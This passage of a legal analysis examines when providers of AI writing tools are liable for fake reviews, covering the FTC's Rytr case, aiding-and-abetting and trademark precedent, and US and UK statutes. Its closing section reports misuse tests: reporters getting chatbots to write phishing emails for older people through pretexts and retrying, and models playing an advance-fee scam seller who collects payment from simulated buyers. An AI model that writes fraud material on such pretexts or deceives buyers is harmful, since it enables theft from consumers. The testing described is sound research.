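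Providers can still argue that a model is a neutral tool, since it responds to the user's prompt and draws on text that other people wrote. That argument works reasonably well for summaries and quotations, but not for an invented dog that appears in neither the prompt nor any source about the product. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, though not in a ruling, that text an AI system generates goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's content and would not be protected.

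Even if a court finds that a provider did not author the deceptive content, Section 230 may not protect it against the FTC. In its 2016 decision against the advertising network LeadClick, which Ferguson cited on knowledge, the Second Circuit also rejected a Section 230 defence, partly because the FTC was holding the company liable for its own deceptive conduct and not as a publisher of other people's statements. This gives the agency another reason to describe means and instrumentalities as direct liability.

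Section 230 is therefore most useful to a provider when the manufacturer dictates every lie and wants only the grammar fixed. Courts have generally held that a company keeps its Section 230 protection even after someone tells it that the content is unlawful. If a court treated the polished review as entirely the manufacturer's words, and the claim as one about publishing them, the provider could be protected even if its records contained the manufacturer's plain admission of fraud.

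## Social media, guns and generic drugs: how much a supplier must know

Copyright law and Section 230 can protect a company that knew what its customer was doing. Knowledge matters more in the general law of aiding and abetting, but the U.S. Supreme Court set a high standard for liability in two recent cases. Neither case was about misleading consumers, and Commissioner Swindle doubted that the FTC could use aiding and abetting. But the two decisions are the Court's fullest recent account of when helping a wrongdoer counts as taking part in the wrong.

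### A nightclub attack and a burglar's bookkeeper

In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a 2016 statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). ISIS had used the companies' sites for years to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda. The family said that the companies knew this and removed too little of the material, and that their recommendation algorithms showed ISIS videos to the people most likely to watch them.

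All nine justices sided with the companies. Justice Thomas, who later wrote the *Cox* opinion, wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". He started from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about Bernard Welch, a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there and may not have known about the killing. But she did the bookkeeping for his trade in stolen antiques and jewellery, took customers' checks in her own name and never recorded a payment to a supplier. A court held her liable for the death because she had helped with every burglary, and violence is a foreseeable risk of burglary.

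The helper must knowingly give substantial help, and Thomas explained that courts weigh the knowledge and the help together. A court can more easily infer that the helper meant to take part if the help was direct and extraordinary, but it needs stronger evidence of the helper's state of mind if the help was slight or remote.

The family had little evidence of either. They did not allege that the gunman had ever used the sites or that ISIS had used them to plan the attack. The companies had treated ISIS like their billion other users. Most of the complaint was about what the companies had failed to do, and the law rarely makes a bystander liable for failing to act. Thomas knew of no duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service illegally, though he allowed that one might exist in some situations.

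The family made a more specific allegation against Google, that it had reviewed and approved some ISIS videos before sharing advertising revenue with whoever posted them. The allegation failed because the family had not said how much money was involved. Thomas wrote that, as far as the complaint showed, Google might have approved one video and paid out $50.

The provider of a writing model is closer to the deception than these companies were to the attack. They carried videos that ISIS had made, whereas a model writes the review that the shampoo's manufacturer posts. On Thomas's sliding scale, a court might therefore accept less evidence of the provider's state of mind. The provider would reply that its model answers everyone in the same way, like the recommendation algorithms that Thomas called "agnostic as to the nature of the content". That is a good answer for the bare request about dog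 shampoo, but a weaker one if the manufacturer asks for something that will pass as a customer's, because the model then fits its words to the deception. Even then, somebody at the provider would have to be aware of what was happening, and usually nobody there reads the request.

Justice Jackson joined the *Taamneh* opinion but warned that its general principles do not necessarily carry over to other areas of law. The decision interprets a terrorism statute, and a court applying Section 5 could depart from it.

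### Gun makers two steps from the buyer

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers in 2021 over weapons that traffickers buy in the United States and deliver to drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most suits against gun makers over crimes others commit with their guns. To avoid this bar, Mexico alleged that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers.

The Court, again unanimous, rejected the claim in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, had little doubt that some dealers sell to traffickers and that the manufacturers know it. But Mexico had not identified a single illegal sale that a manufacturer had helped with, or named the dishonest dealers. It cited a newspaper's list of the 12 dealers that had sold the most guns later recovered at Mexican crime scenes, but the newspaper had explained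 that these dealers might be on the list only because of their size or location. The manufacturers sold to distributors, which sold to the dealers, and Mexico had not explained how a manufacturer would learn what a particular dealer was doing.

Mexico argued that the manufacturers could at least have banned bulk sales or monitored the dealers. Kagan agreed that responsible manufacturers might well take those steps, but she treated not taking them as a failure to act, like that of the social media companies. She wrote that someone can aid and abet a whole category of crimes without knowing about each one, but only if their help is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable".

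Kagan also doubted that a manufacturer would be liable even if it knew which dealers were dishonest, as long as it sold to them on the same terms as everyone else, but she did not have to decide the point. If she is right, aiding-and-abetting law would protect suppliers almost as well as *Cox* does. Justice Sotomayor, who relied on both decisions in *Cox*, was more willing to infer intent from certain knowledge.

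The manufacturers' designs did not prove intent either. Colt sold a pistol with an image of the Mexican revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, and Mexico said the cartels coveted guns like it. Kagan answered that such guns may also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. The same reasoning would help a company accused of designing a review form for dishonest users, if it could show that honest customers wanted the form too.

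A provider that sells access to its model through another company's product is somewhat like the gun makers, since the person who lies is two steps away. But the provider often receives the text of each request, whereas a gun maker does not see the shop's sales.

### Sugar for distillers and morphine for a doctor

Courts had worked on the same problem in the 1940s. *United States v. Falcone* (1940) concerned businesses whose sugar, yeast and cans sometimes ended up with illegal distillers. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit thought that a seller who knows about a customer's crime is not part of it unless he takes steps to "promote" it and "make it his own". The Supreme Court agreed that the suppliers' conspiracy convictions could not stand.

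Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that had supplied morphine to a small-town doctor, John Tate. According to Kagan's summary, an average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, while Tate bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. Because his tablets were twice as strong, he was buying 300 to 360 times that maximum amount of morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. The federal Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

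The quantity of morphine showed what Tate was doing, but only because the Court knew how much an honest doctor would need. Mexico had no such comparison for its 12 dealers. The pharmacy kept selling after the warning, which showed that it was at least willing to accept the crime. Its discounts and sales pressure showed that it wanted more of it. The Court also required less evidence that a seller knew of the unlawful use for morphine than for sugar, because the law restricted morphine as a dangerous product. Kagan put most weight on the pharmacy's active encouragement.

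Large orders over a long period can therefore prove knowledge fairly easily, but they prove intent only if the seller also did something to maintain or increase the trade. One Rytr subscriber generated 83,000 reviews of moving services. That number alone makes honest use unlikely, but Rytr offered the same unlimited plan to everyone, the FTC did not allege that anyone had warned the company about that subscriber, and text is an ordinary product like sugar. The case would look much more like *Direct Sales* if a Rytr salesperson had noticed the account and called to offer a better price for twice as many reviews.

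### Copied capsules

A supplier can be liable with less knowledge under trademark law. Ives Laboratories sold cyclandelate, a drug for blood vessel diseases, as Cyclospasmol, in blue or blue and red capsules depending on the dose. After the patent expired in 1972, other companies sold the same drug in capsules of the same colours. Pharmacists dispensed the capsules in their own bottles, and some labelled bottles of the cheaper generic "Cyclospasmol". Ives sued the generic manufacturers, arguing that the identical colours encouraged the mislabelling.

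Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Inwood Laboratories, Inc. v. Ives Laboratories, Inc.* (1982) said the manufacturers would be liable if they had intentionally induced pharmacists to mislabel the drugs, or had kept supplying a pharmacist they knew or had reason to know was mislabelling them. The trial judge had found neither. Ives had sent test shoppers to 83 New York pharmacists, 35 of whom dispensed a generic. Ten of those put the brand name on the label, but nine of the ten told the shopper about the substitution, and only one charged the brand's price. The judge thought the pharmacists had mostly misunderstood the state's rules on substitution. An appeals court drew harsher conclusions from the evidence, and the Supreme Court reversed it for replacing the judge's findings with its own.

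In a footnote she rejected a looser standard, under which a manufacturer would be liable if it "could reasonably anticipate" that pharmacists would cheat, calling it "watered down" and incorrect. Justice Byron White, concurring, worried that the appeals court had applied that standard. He wrote that a company's ability to foresee some cheating by unknown pharmacists should not be enough to make it liable.

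The capsules are a useful comparison for a writing tool because the same feature served honest and dishonest people. Identical colours made it easier to pass off the generic as the brand. But the trial judge also found that many elderly patients associated the colour with the medicine's effect, that some used it to tell their pills apart, and that it could help to identify a drug in an emergency. Natural-sounding prose similarly helps both a dog owner who writes badly and a manufacturer posing as a dog owner. O'Connor accepted that the colours' usefulness gave the companies a legitimate reason to copy them. Under her rule they could keep selling the capsules, but not to a pharmacist they had reason to know was passing them off as the brand.

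### Counterfeit Tiffany jewellery on eBay

Tiffany, the jeweller, later tried to use this rule against an online marketplace. According to the trademark blog Secondary Meaning (2010), Tiffany presented evidence that nearly three-quarters of the goods sold under its name on eBay were counterfeit. eBay took down listings that Tiffany reported but refused to look for counterfeits before listings appeared. In *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. et al v eBay Inc* (2008), the trial judge in the Southern District of New York described the dispute as one over who should bear the burden of policing Tiffany's trademarks.

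Tiffany wanted the court to use the standard from the Restatement of Unfair Competition, an influential summary of the law by legal scholars. That standard would require a supplier to take reasonable precautions whenever it can reasonably anticipate infringement (Lopez, 2008, *Lack of Specific Knowledge and Fair Use Protect Service Websites*). The judge applied *Inwood* instead. In *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc* (2010), the Second Circuit upheld his ruling on trademark infringement. It held that, to be liable, eBay needed some knowledge of "which particular listings are infringing or will infringe in the future" (quoted in Macedo and Kasdan, 2010, *The 2nd Circuit Stance on Tiffany v. eBay*).

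That is a narrow reading of "reason to know", as the court admitted. Under O'Connor's rule, a manufacturer that has reason to know a pharmacist is cheating must stop supplying that pharmacist. The Second Circuit's rule applies to the individual listing instead. For a writing tool, the difference is between having reason to distrust an account and knowing that a particular draft is for a fake review. A provider could have strong grounds to distrust an account without knowing which of its drafts anyone had posted.

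eBay's own conduct may also have helped it. It employed more than 200 people to fight infringement and used "fraud engines" to screen out counterfeits early, and the law firm Foley thought these efforts clearly impressed the court. A marketplace that did nothing might fare worse. The ruling also leaves some doctrine open: eBay had accepted the *Inwood* test for the appeal, so the court assumed without deciding that the test applied. Goldman (2010), in *eBay Mostly Beats Tiffany in the Second Circuit*, complained that the opinion avoided key questions and that parts of it were specific to eBay.

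The Second Circuit did hold, however, that a service with reason to suspect its users "may not shield itself from learning" about particular infringements by looking the other way (quoted by the law firm Pattishall, 2010). Lawyers call this wilful blindness. The Supreme Court defined it in a 2011 patent case, which Ochoa summarises. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so carelessness and recklessness are not enough.

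On that definition, a provider is wilfully blind if it deletes its logs because an employee has warned that they are full of fake reviews. It probably isn't if it keeps no logs because hospitals and law firms demand confidentiality. A company that never thought to look isn't wilfully blind either, although on a broad reading of *Inwood* it might still have had reason to know.

### Why trademark law may fit deception better

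O'Connor noted that mislabelling harms buyers as well as the trademark's owner, because buyers can no longer tell competing manufacturers' goods apart. Fake reviews do similar damage, since shoppers can no longer rely on reviews to tell which shampoo works. Copyright infringement usually misleads nobody, because a person who downloads a pirated song generally gets the song they wanted.

The rule in *Inwood* also has much the same origin as the means and instrumentalities doctrine. It goes back partly to a 1924 Supreme Court case about two quinine preparations, Coco-Quinine and Quin-Coco. The maker of Quin-Coco had encouraged druggists to supply it to customers who asked for Coco-Quinine. The Court described the wrong as "designedly enabling the dealers to palm off" one preparation as the other. Two years earlier, Brandeis had condemned Winsted for giving shopkeepers the means to sell mixed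 underwear as wool. In both cases the Court held the manufacturer responsible for what it had helped retailers do, even though the manufacturer never dealt with the shoppers.

Trademark law is an imperfect model, however. Trademark owners have commercial reasons to stretch it, and Ives's suit would have kept rivals from using familiar colours after Ives's patent had expired. Tiffany could also recognise its own jewellery and tell eBay which listings were false. Fake reviews are much harder to trace, so a rule requiring knowledge of each one would rarely make the toolmaker liable. *Inwood*'s original focus on the customer suits fake reviews better.

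It is uncertain whether *Inwood* is still good law after *Cox*. Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues (2026), in a commentary for the *Trademark Reporter*, expect *Cox* to have significant implications for contributory trademark infringement. The best argument for extending *Cox* is that judges created secondary liability in trademark law too, so Thomas's point about Congress's silence also applies there. But he declined only to expand copyright liability "beyond those precedents", and the Court's trademark precedent already covers a supplier with reason to know of infringement. *Cox* also did not overrule *Inwood*, and lower courts must normally follow a Supreme Court decision that directly governs their case, even if a later one has weakened its reasoning.

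### A ladder of knowledge

These rules differ mainly in how much the supplier must know about the particular deception. The provider of a writing tool may know only that some of its users deceive people. It knows more if it has seen that one account looks suspicious, perhaps because of the number of reviews the account requests. It knows the most if it has read a request that states a deceptive purpose, such as the shampoo manufacturer's admission. The table assumes that the provider keeps serving the customer and that the customer posts the reviews.

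| Rule | Some users deceive | This account looks suspicious | This request states a deceptive purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Restatement's duty, which the trial judge in *Tiffany* rejected | Liable if it took no reasonable precautions | Liable if it took no reasonable precautions | Liable |
| *Inwood* | Not liable | Liable if the signs give it reason to know | Liable |
| *Tiffany* | Not liable | Not liable, unless it deliberately avoids finding out more | Liable |
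| Aiding and abetting, after *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* | Not liable | Probably not liable, unless it also encourages the customer, as Direct Sales did | Probably liable, though Kagan's doubt about known offenders leaves room for argument |

Ferguson's test for means and instrumentalities requires the same level of knowledge as *Inwood*. Under *Cox*, no level of knowledge is enough by itself to make a supplier liable. The unfairness standard in *Neovi* can apply even to a supplier with the lowest level of knowledge, if the predictable harm outweighs the service's benefits.

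A provider can learn more about what a customer is doing while serving them, often faster than the companies in these cases could. eBay depended largely on Tiffany to tell it which listings were false, and the authorities only occasionally told gun makers where a weapon had ended up. People using a writing model often explain what the text is for, because doing so gets them a better draft. But a careful liar can leave the explanation out and still get a usable review. If liability required the customer to have stated a deceptive purpose, the law would mostly catch careless people. Whether a court follows *Inwood* or *Tiffany* on suspicious accounts therefore matters a great deal when someone is producing fake reviews in bulk.

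## Laws that say when a tool's supplier is liable

Legislatures and agencies can avoid the dispute between *Inwood* and *Tiffany* by specifying what a supplier must know to be liable. Several have done so in rules on telephone sales, impersonation, fraud and fake reviews. Other rules depend on what a tool is for and largely ignore what its supplier knows about any customer. Few of these rules, read literally, would have covered Rytr, but their wording can still be tested against the facts of its case.

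### Telephone sales

The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, in force since 1995, prohibits giving "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer when the helper "knows or consciously avoids knowing" that the seller is violating the rule. Congress had authorised the agency to cover people who assist deceptive telemarketing, so the FTC does not have to argue that the help is itself deceptive.

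Substantial assistance is usually easy to prove. The FTC said in 1995 that cleaning a telemarketer's office would not qualify, but its first draft of the rule had listed supplying a script as an example. A company whose model writes the sales pitch for a fraudulent call would therefore probably have given enough help, and the dispute would be about what the company knew.

In *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Chapman* (2013), the 10th Circuit reviewed a judgment against Maggie Chapman, who had assisted companies selling grant-related goods and services. The companies falsely told consumers that they were guaranteed or likely to receive a grant. The trial judge had found that Chapman knew about the deception or consciously avoided knowing about it.

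The same provision can apply to a supplier of ordinary business products. Credit Repair Cloud sells products and services to people who want to start a credit repair business. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which can also enforce the rule, alleged that the company had substantially assisted customers who charged illegal advance fees. In *CFPB v. Rosen et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California let the claim go ahead, even though there are many honest ways to run a credit repair business. At that stage, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true.

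If the same words applied to fake reviews, Rytr would win on the facts the FTC alleged. The rule requires a customer who "is engaged in" a violation, and the FTC had not identified a published review. It also did not allege that anyone at Rytr knew about one or had avoided finding out. The subscriber who generated 83,000 reviews would matter only if someone at the company had become suspicious and decided not to investigate.

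### The impersonation proposal

In October 2022, the FTC proposed a broader rule that would have prohibited providing the means and instrumentalities for impersonating a business or a government agency, regardless of what the supplier knew. The agency's model violation was making and selling official-looking badges for federal tax agents, according to the law firm note *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*. A telephone company needs the protection of a knowledge requirement, though a seller of fake badges hardly does.

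Twenty-two commenters addressed this part of the proposal, the FTC reported, and most supported it. Some pointed out that many scammers are abroad, beyond the reach of American courts, but depend on American payment processors and internet providers. Several supporters wanted the rule to specify a state of mind, though they disagreed about which:

- USTelecom, a trade group for telecommunications companies, suggested knowledge or "reason to expect", which is close to the formula in *Shell*.
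- The Consumer Technology Association preferred knowledge or conscious avoidance, as in the telemarketing rule.
- NCTA, which represents cable companies, wanted the FTC to prove both actual knowledge and an inherently deceptive product.
- An industry group that works against spam and other abuse wanted proof of wilfulness or bad faith as well.

In March 2024 the FTC split its impersonation rule in two. The *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), in force since that April, covers only impersonators. A separate proposal would have prohibited supplying goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that they will be used in unlawful impersonation. Ferguson cited this change in his Rytr dissent as a sign that Section 5 itself requires knowledge.

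The new wording left unclear whether a supplier must know that a particular customer is an impostor or only that some customers will be. Every large email provider knows that its service "will be used" by some impostor, which might meet the standard if it is read literally. Ferguson read the standard as requiring knowledge about the particular customer. Public Knowledge (2024) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to go further and require actual knowledge or wilful ignorance of specific unlawful uses, to protect developers of general-purpose tools. By contrast, the Consumer Federation of America (2024) and other groups urged the FTC to adopt supplier liability, partly because generative AI can make impersonation easier.

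The proposal would have added a ban on impersonating individuals, "whether real or fictitious". The FTC was mainly concerned with romance scams and callers who pretend to be a grandchild in trouble, but the ban might also have covered fake reviews, since a shampoo manufacturer who poses as a delighted dog owner is arguably impersonating a fictitious individual. Rytr would then have faced much the same standard as in Ferguson's test, which it plausibly failed for its heaviest accounts.

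A rule would also have made it easier for the FTC to recover money. Since the Supreme Court limited its powers in 2021, the agency generally has to win a case before an administrative judge and then sue in federal court, where it must show dishonest or fraudulent conduct. When a company breaks a rule, the agency can go straight to court for refunds and civil penalties.

The FTC maintained that the proposal would not change what was legal and "would not create or impose any compliance costs". Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, disputed both claims. It was right to doubt the claim about costs, because a company that can be liable for what it had reason to know will want someone to read its complaints and look at unusual accounts. The claim about legality is hard to reconcile with the FTC's own case against Rytr. Six months after presenting a knowledge-based rule as a restatement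 of existing law, the agency brought a means and instrumentalities count that did not allege knowledge.

The supplier provision never took effect. In a notice published in the Federal Register (2024) on December 26, ten days after the final Rytr order, the FTC said it would not proceed with the provision "at this time". Its only explanation was that it had considered the matter further. Because it dropped the provision, the FTC did not have to answer SIIA, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association, which had all asked whether the rule would require companies to police misuse, and at what cost.

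On September 24, 2026, the FTC (2026) issued an advance notice, an early step before a formal proposal, asking for comments on whether to update the rule to address advertising platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's concern about platforms that "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", legitimate or not. A platform that is paid to find an audience for a scam is more closely connected to the victims than the company whose software wrote the advertisement.

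### The American rule on fake reviews

Under the FTC's Consumer Review Rule, a business may not "write, create, or sell" a consumer review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. The FTC's announcement gave AI-generated fake reviews as an example of reviews by people who do not exist. All five commissioners voted for the rule in August 2024, including the two who later dissented in Rytr. It took effect on October 21, 2024, after Rytr had withdrawn its form.

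This part of the rule has no knowledge requirement, whereas a company that buys reviews of its own products is liable only if it "knew or should have known" that they were false. The difference makes sense if this part is about people who make up reviews, since they can hardly be unaware that the reviews are false. It makes less sense if a company "creates" a review whenever its model drafts one.

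On that broad reading, a provider could violate the rule because a user lied to it. Someone could falsely claim to own a dog, describe how the shampoo had worked and ask for a polished version, and the provider would have created a fake review with no way of knowing it was fake. The Munich court's approach to song lyrics somewhat supports treating the provider as the author of invented details. But the FTC was regulating deception, and a court would have good reason to limit "create" to businesses that make up reviews for publication.

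The rule's treatment of fake followers supports the narrower reading, because the FTC expressly restricted their sale but wrote no matching provision for review-writing software. The rule prohibits selling or distributing fake indicators of social media influence that the seller "knew or should have known to be fake" and that buyers can use to misrepresent their importance for a commercial purpose. That wording would have fitted Devumi, a seller of fake followers, almost perfectly.

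Rytr would have had a simpler defence, because the complaint against it contained only drafts. The rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation that someone has submitted and a website or platform has published, so a draft in a user's account does not qualify. Even with a published review, the FTC could obtain civil penalties only by also proving that the company knew the rule prohibited its conduct, or that such knowledge was "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances".

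### Fraud tools in British law

Section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, prohibits making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply an article for use in fraud. The prosecution must prove either that the supplier knew the article was "designed or adapted" for use in connection with fraud, or that the supplier intended someone to use it to commit or assist fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years.

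An article can be "any program or data held in electronic form". The government's explanatory notes to the Act give the example of a device that makes an electricity meter run wrongly. Their electronic examples include a program that generates credit card numbers, as well as draft letters for advance-fee frauds, in which the victim pays a fee in the hope of receiving a larger sum.

The draft letters show that a prosecutor can treat text, including text from a writing tool, as the article. A manufacturer who dishonestly posts an invented review to increase sales probably commits fraud by false representation, and the draft of that review would be data made for use in the fraud. But the supplier of the draft is not liable under section 7 if it does not know what the draft is for and does not intend fraud.

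A claim against Rytr over its review form would be weak, because the form produced honest and dishonest drafts by the same method and the FTC had no evidence that anyone at Rytr had designed it for fraud. The result would be different if someone at Rytr had written in an internal message that the form invented personal details so that sellers could pass as customers, even if the company had never looked at a user's account.

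The difficulty in prosecuting a supplier over a single draft is finding someone who knew it was deceptive. If an employee reads the manufacturer's admission and supplies the review anyway, that employee may well be guilty. Prosecutors could then try to attribute the employee's knowledge to the company, which is easier if the employee is a senior manager. If only the model has processed the admission, it is doubtful that anyone had the knowledge the criminal law requires.

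### Britain's ban on helping with fake reviews

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 comes closest to specifically addressing services like Rytr. Its consumer protection provisions, in force since April 2025, prohibit submitting or commissioning a fake review, defined as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". They also prohibit offering services to traders for such conduct or for its "facilitation". The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the ban, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

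The ban on facilitation has no express knowledge requirement. It also applies to offering the tool, so the CMA would not need to trace a published review back to it. Proof of knowledge and a link to a published review were the two biggest gaps in the American case. Because the Act lists the practice as unfair in all circumstances, the CMA does not have to weigh the benefits, whereas the FTC must do so under its unfairness test.

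Rytr's defence would depend on what it means to offer a service *for* facilitating fake reviews. If "for" refers to the service's effect, anyone who sells a word processor to a business could be liable, which Parliament can hardly have intended. If it refers to the purpose of the offer, the CMA would have to look at how Rytr presented its tool and to whom. Rytr seems to have marketed its service to companies and entrepreneurs. But honest customers, who are not traders, could use the same form, and Rytr had not advertised it for inventing reviews.

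The CMA published guidance on fake reviews when the ban began. Much of it is about websites that publish reviews. These websites must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake reviews, such as assessing the risk and investigating suspicious reviews. Those steps suit a company that can see the posted review and the account behind it. A toolmaker has different evidence, so it could follow the general approach but use few of the checks.

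### Rules about a tool's main purpose

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, restricts devices that break the digital locks on films, software and other works. Supplying such a device is unlawful if it is "primarily designed or produced" to get around a lock, if it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that, or if the supplier knowingly markets it for that use.

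Section 1201's tests are close to those that courts used for punchboards, video recorders and file-sharing software, but they are stricter than the test in *Sony*. A product that could have substantial lawful uses may still fail the second test if it has few in practice. The section also covers any "component, or part thereof", so a supplier cannot avoid liability for a lock-breaking feature by building it into a larger program. In *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004), a federal judge in California ruled against DVD-copying software even though its maker argued that customers could use it to make lawful backup copies.

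Under the second test, Rytr's liability would depend on how many people used the review form honestly, which nobody had measured. One reason not to copy this law too closely is that Congress wanted to stop people from breaking the locks, whatever they did afterwards, whereas a draft review does no harm by itself.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, applies a similar idea to AI imitation. A person can be liable for making available software or another tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. The Act does not cover a written review by an invented dog owner, because the review does not reproduce a real person's voice or likeness.

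But the Tennessee law has the same difficulty with dual-use tools. An actor can clone her own voice to save time in the studio, and a fraudster can use the same program to clone it without her permission. The program's function alone therefore doesn't show whether unauthorised copying is its primary use. A voice-cloning service sold with a menu of famous singers who had not consented would be a much easier case, as would a review form with ready-made customer identities.

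### Rytr under each wording

Suppose a legislature banned supplying tools for fake reviews and took its key words from one of these laws. The table starts from the FTC's allegations against Rytr.

| Key words | Result for Rytr | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| "knows or consciously avoids knowing" | Not liable | An employee recognised that a customer was posting fakes, and Rytr kept serving the account |
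| "knowledge or reason to know" | Possibly liable for its heaviest accounts | An innocent explanation for the volume, or proof that Rytr had no practical way to notice it |
| Knowing that the tool is "designed or adapted" for fraud | Not liable | Plans or messages showing that Rytr built the form to invent customers |
| "only limited commercially significant" other use | Uncertain | A reliable survey of what users did with their drafts |
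| "primary purpose or function" | Probably not liable, since the form drafted reviews for honest and dishonest users alike | Proof that most users wanted reviews of things they had never tried |
| Offering a service for "facilitation" | Most exposed, though a purpose requirement might save it | Advertising aimed at fake reviews would hurt Rytr; a form that insisted on the user's own experience would help it |

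A law's wording should also affect the remedy. A supplier that breaks a rule about what it knows can fix the breach by closing the customer's account, but one that breaks a rule about how the tool is designed may have to withdraw the product.

Rules that base liability on a tool's design or main purpose broadly protect providers of general-purpose models, because fraud is unlikely to be the main purpose of a model that also writes software and summarises medical papers. To hold such a provider responsible for a fake review written with its model, a legislature would need a standard based on the provider's knowledge, or a separate duty to take precautions.

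## What chatbots do when asked for phishing emails and fake reviews

A duty to take precautions makes sense only if precautions work, and the evidence that they work in general chatbots is mixed. Most chatbots refuse a request that openly describes a fraud, but many will help if the request looks more innocent or the user tries again. Researchers have mostly tested phishing, sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away passwords and bank details. They have studied fake reviews much less.

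### Phishing emails for older volunteers

In 2025, reporters asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for phishing emails aimed at older Americans. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published that September, reports that the chatbots mostly refused when the request was clearly meant to defraud. All six wrote the emails after a little persuasion or a simple pretext, and four gave detailed advice on running a whole campaign.

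Whether a chatbot refused also depended partly on chance. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later when a reporter made the same request in a new chat. A safeguard that fails occasionally does little to stop someone who can repeat the request for free.

The reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, sent them to 108 older people in California who had volunteered for a study about emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link, which took them to a page explaining the study.

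Reuters compared that 11% with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients had fooled their own employees with 5.8% of their practice scam emails. But the 11% is a share of people, whereas Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of the 268 emails sent succeeded, or about 4.5%. On that measure, the chatbots' emails did no better than the practice scams, although office workers and retired volunteers may well behave differently.

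The study did not compare the emails with ones written by people. Choosing the most persuasive emails probably raised the number of clicks, but the volunteers may have been warier than usual because they knew the study was about emails. The results also don't support a ranking of the chatbots. Volunteers clicked on 8 of the 91 emails from Meta AI, 3 of the 83 from Grok, 1 of the 22 from Claude and none of the 73 from ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

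Heiding and Lermen also tested refusals directly, sending each of six models 40 requests, ten in each of four categories. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to comply. Each of the other four models complied with at least seven of the ten requests in at least one category. The requests in one category did not mention a criminal purpose, so complying with them is not clearly a failure. For example, either a fraudster or a real grandchild might send a message asking a grandparent for money.

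### Tests published in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that chatbots gave criminals much less help. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with police and policy experts on scenarios involving romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. They put fixed sequences of twelve questions to fourteen models and graded 20,088 answers. The models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of answers, while 5.6% contained material that a criminal could use immediately. For two models retrained to remove their safeguards, 22.5% of answers contained such material.

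These results conflict with the phishing test less than they seem to. The reporters could argue with the chatbot when it refused and keep the best of several dozen emails, whereas the Institute asked the same questions whatever the model answered. Writing a single phishing email is also easier than most stages of identity theft.

The models gave more usable answers when the questions looked innocent, scoring an average of 0.86 points higher on a six-point scale. The difference was largest for identity theft, where the questions were more technical. It was smaller for romance scams and executive impersonation, and Mai and colleagues suggest this is because legitimate and harmful requests are harder to tell apart there. Requests for fake reviews are also hard to tell from legitimate ones.

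The newest test, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), from the security company F-Secure, had models carry out a scam themselves. Ten current models each played someone giving away patio furniture on Facebook Marketplace. In the real version of this scam, the seller collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. A second copy of the same model played the buyer, who ranged from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). Running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

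The table shows six of the models, with 120 conversations each.

| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
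| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |

The other four models obtained payment in 89 to 104 conversations and refused once between them.

Squire argues that refusal rates alone are misleading, and the results for Opus support this. Opus rarely refused, but it usually agreed to wait for payment until the furniture arrived, which leaves a scammer with nothing. In 44 conversations it openly declined to follow the script and offered to play an honest seller instead. GPT deserves less credit because it took money from the three less suspicious buyers in all 90 conversations and gave way only to the guarded one, so the protection came from the buyer's caution.

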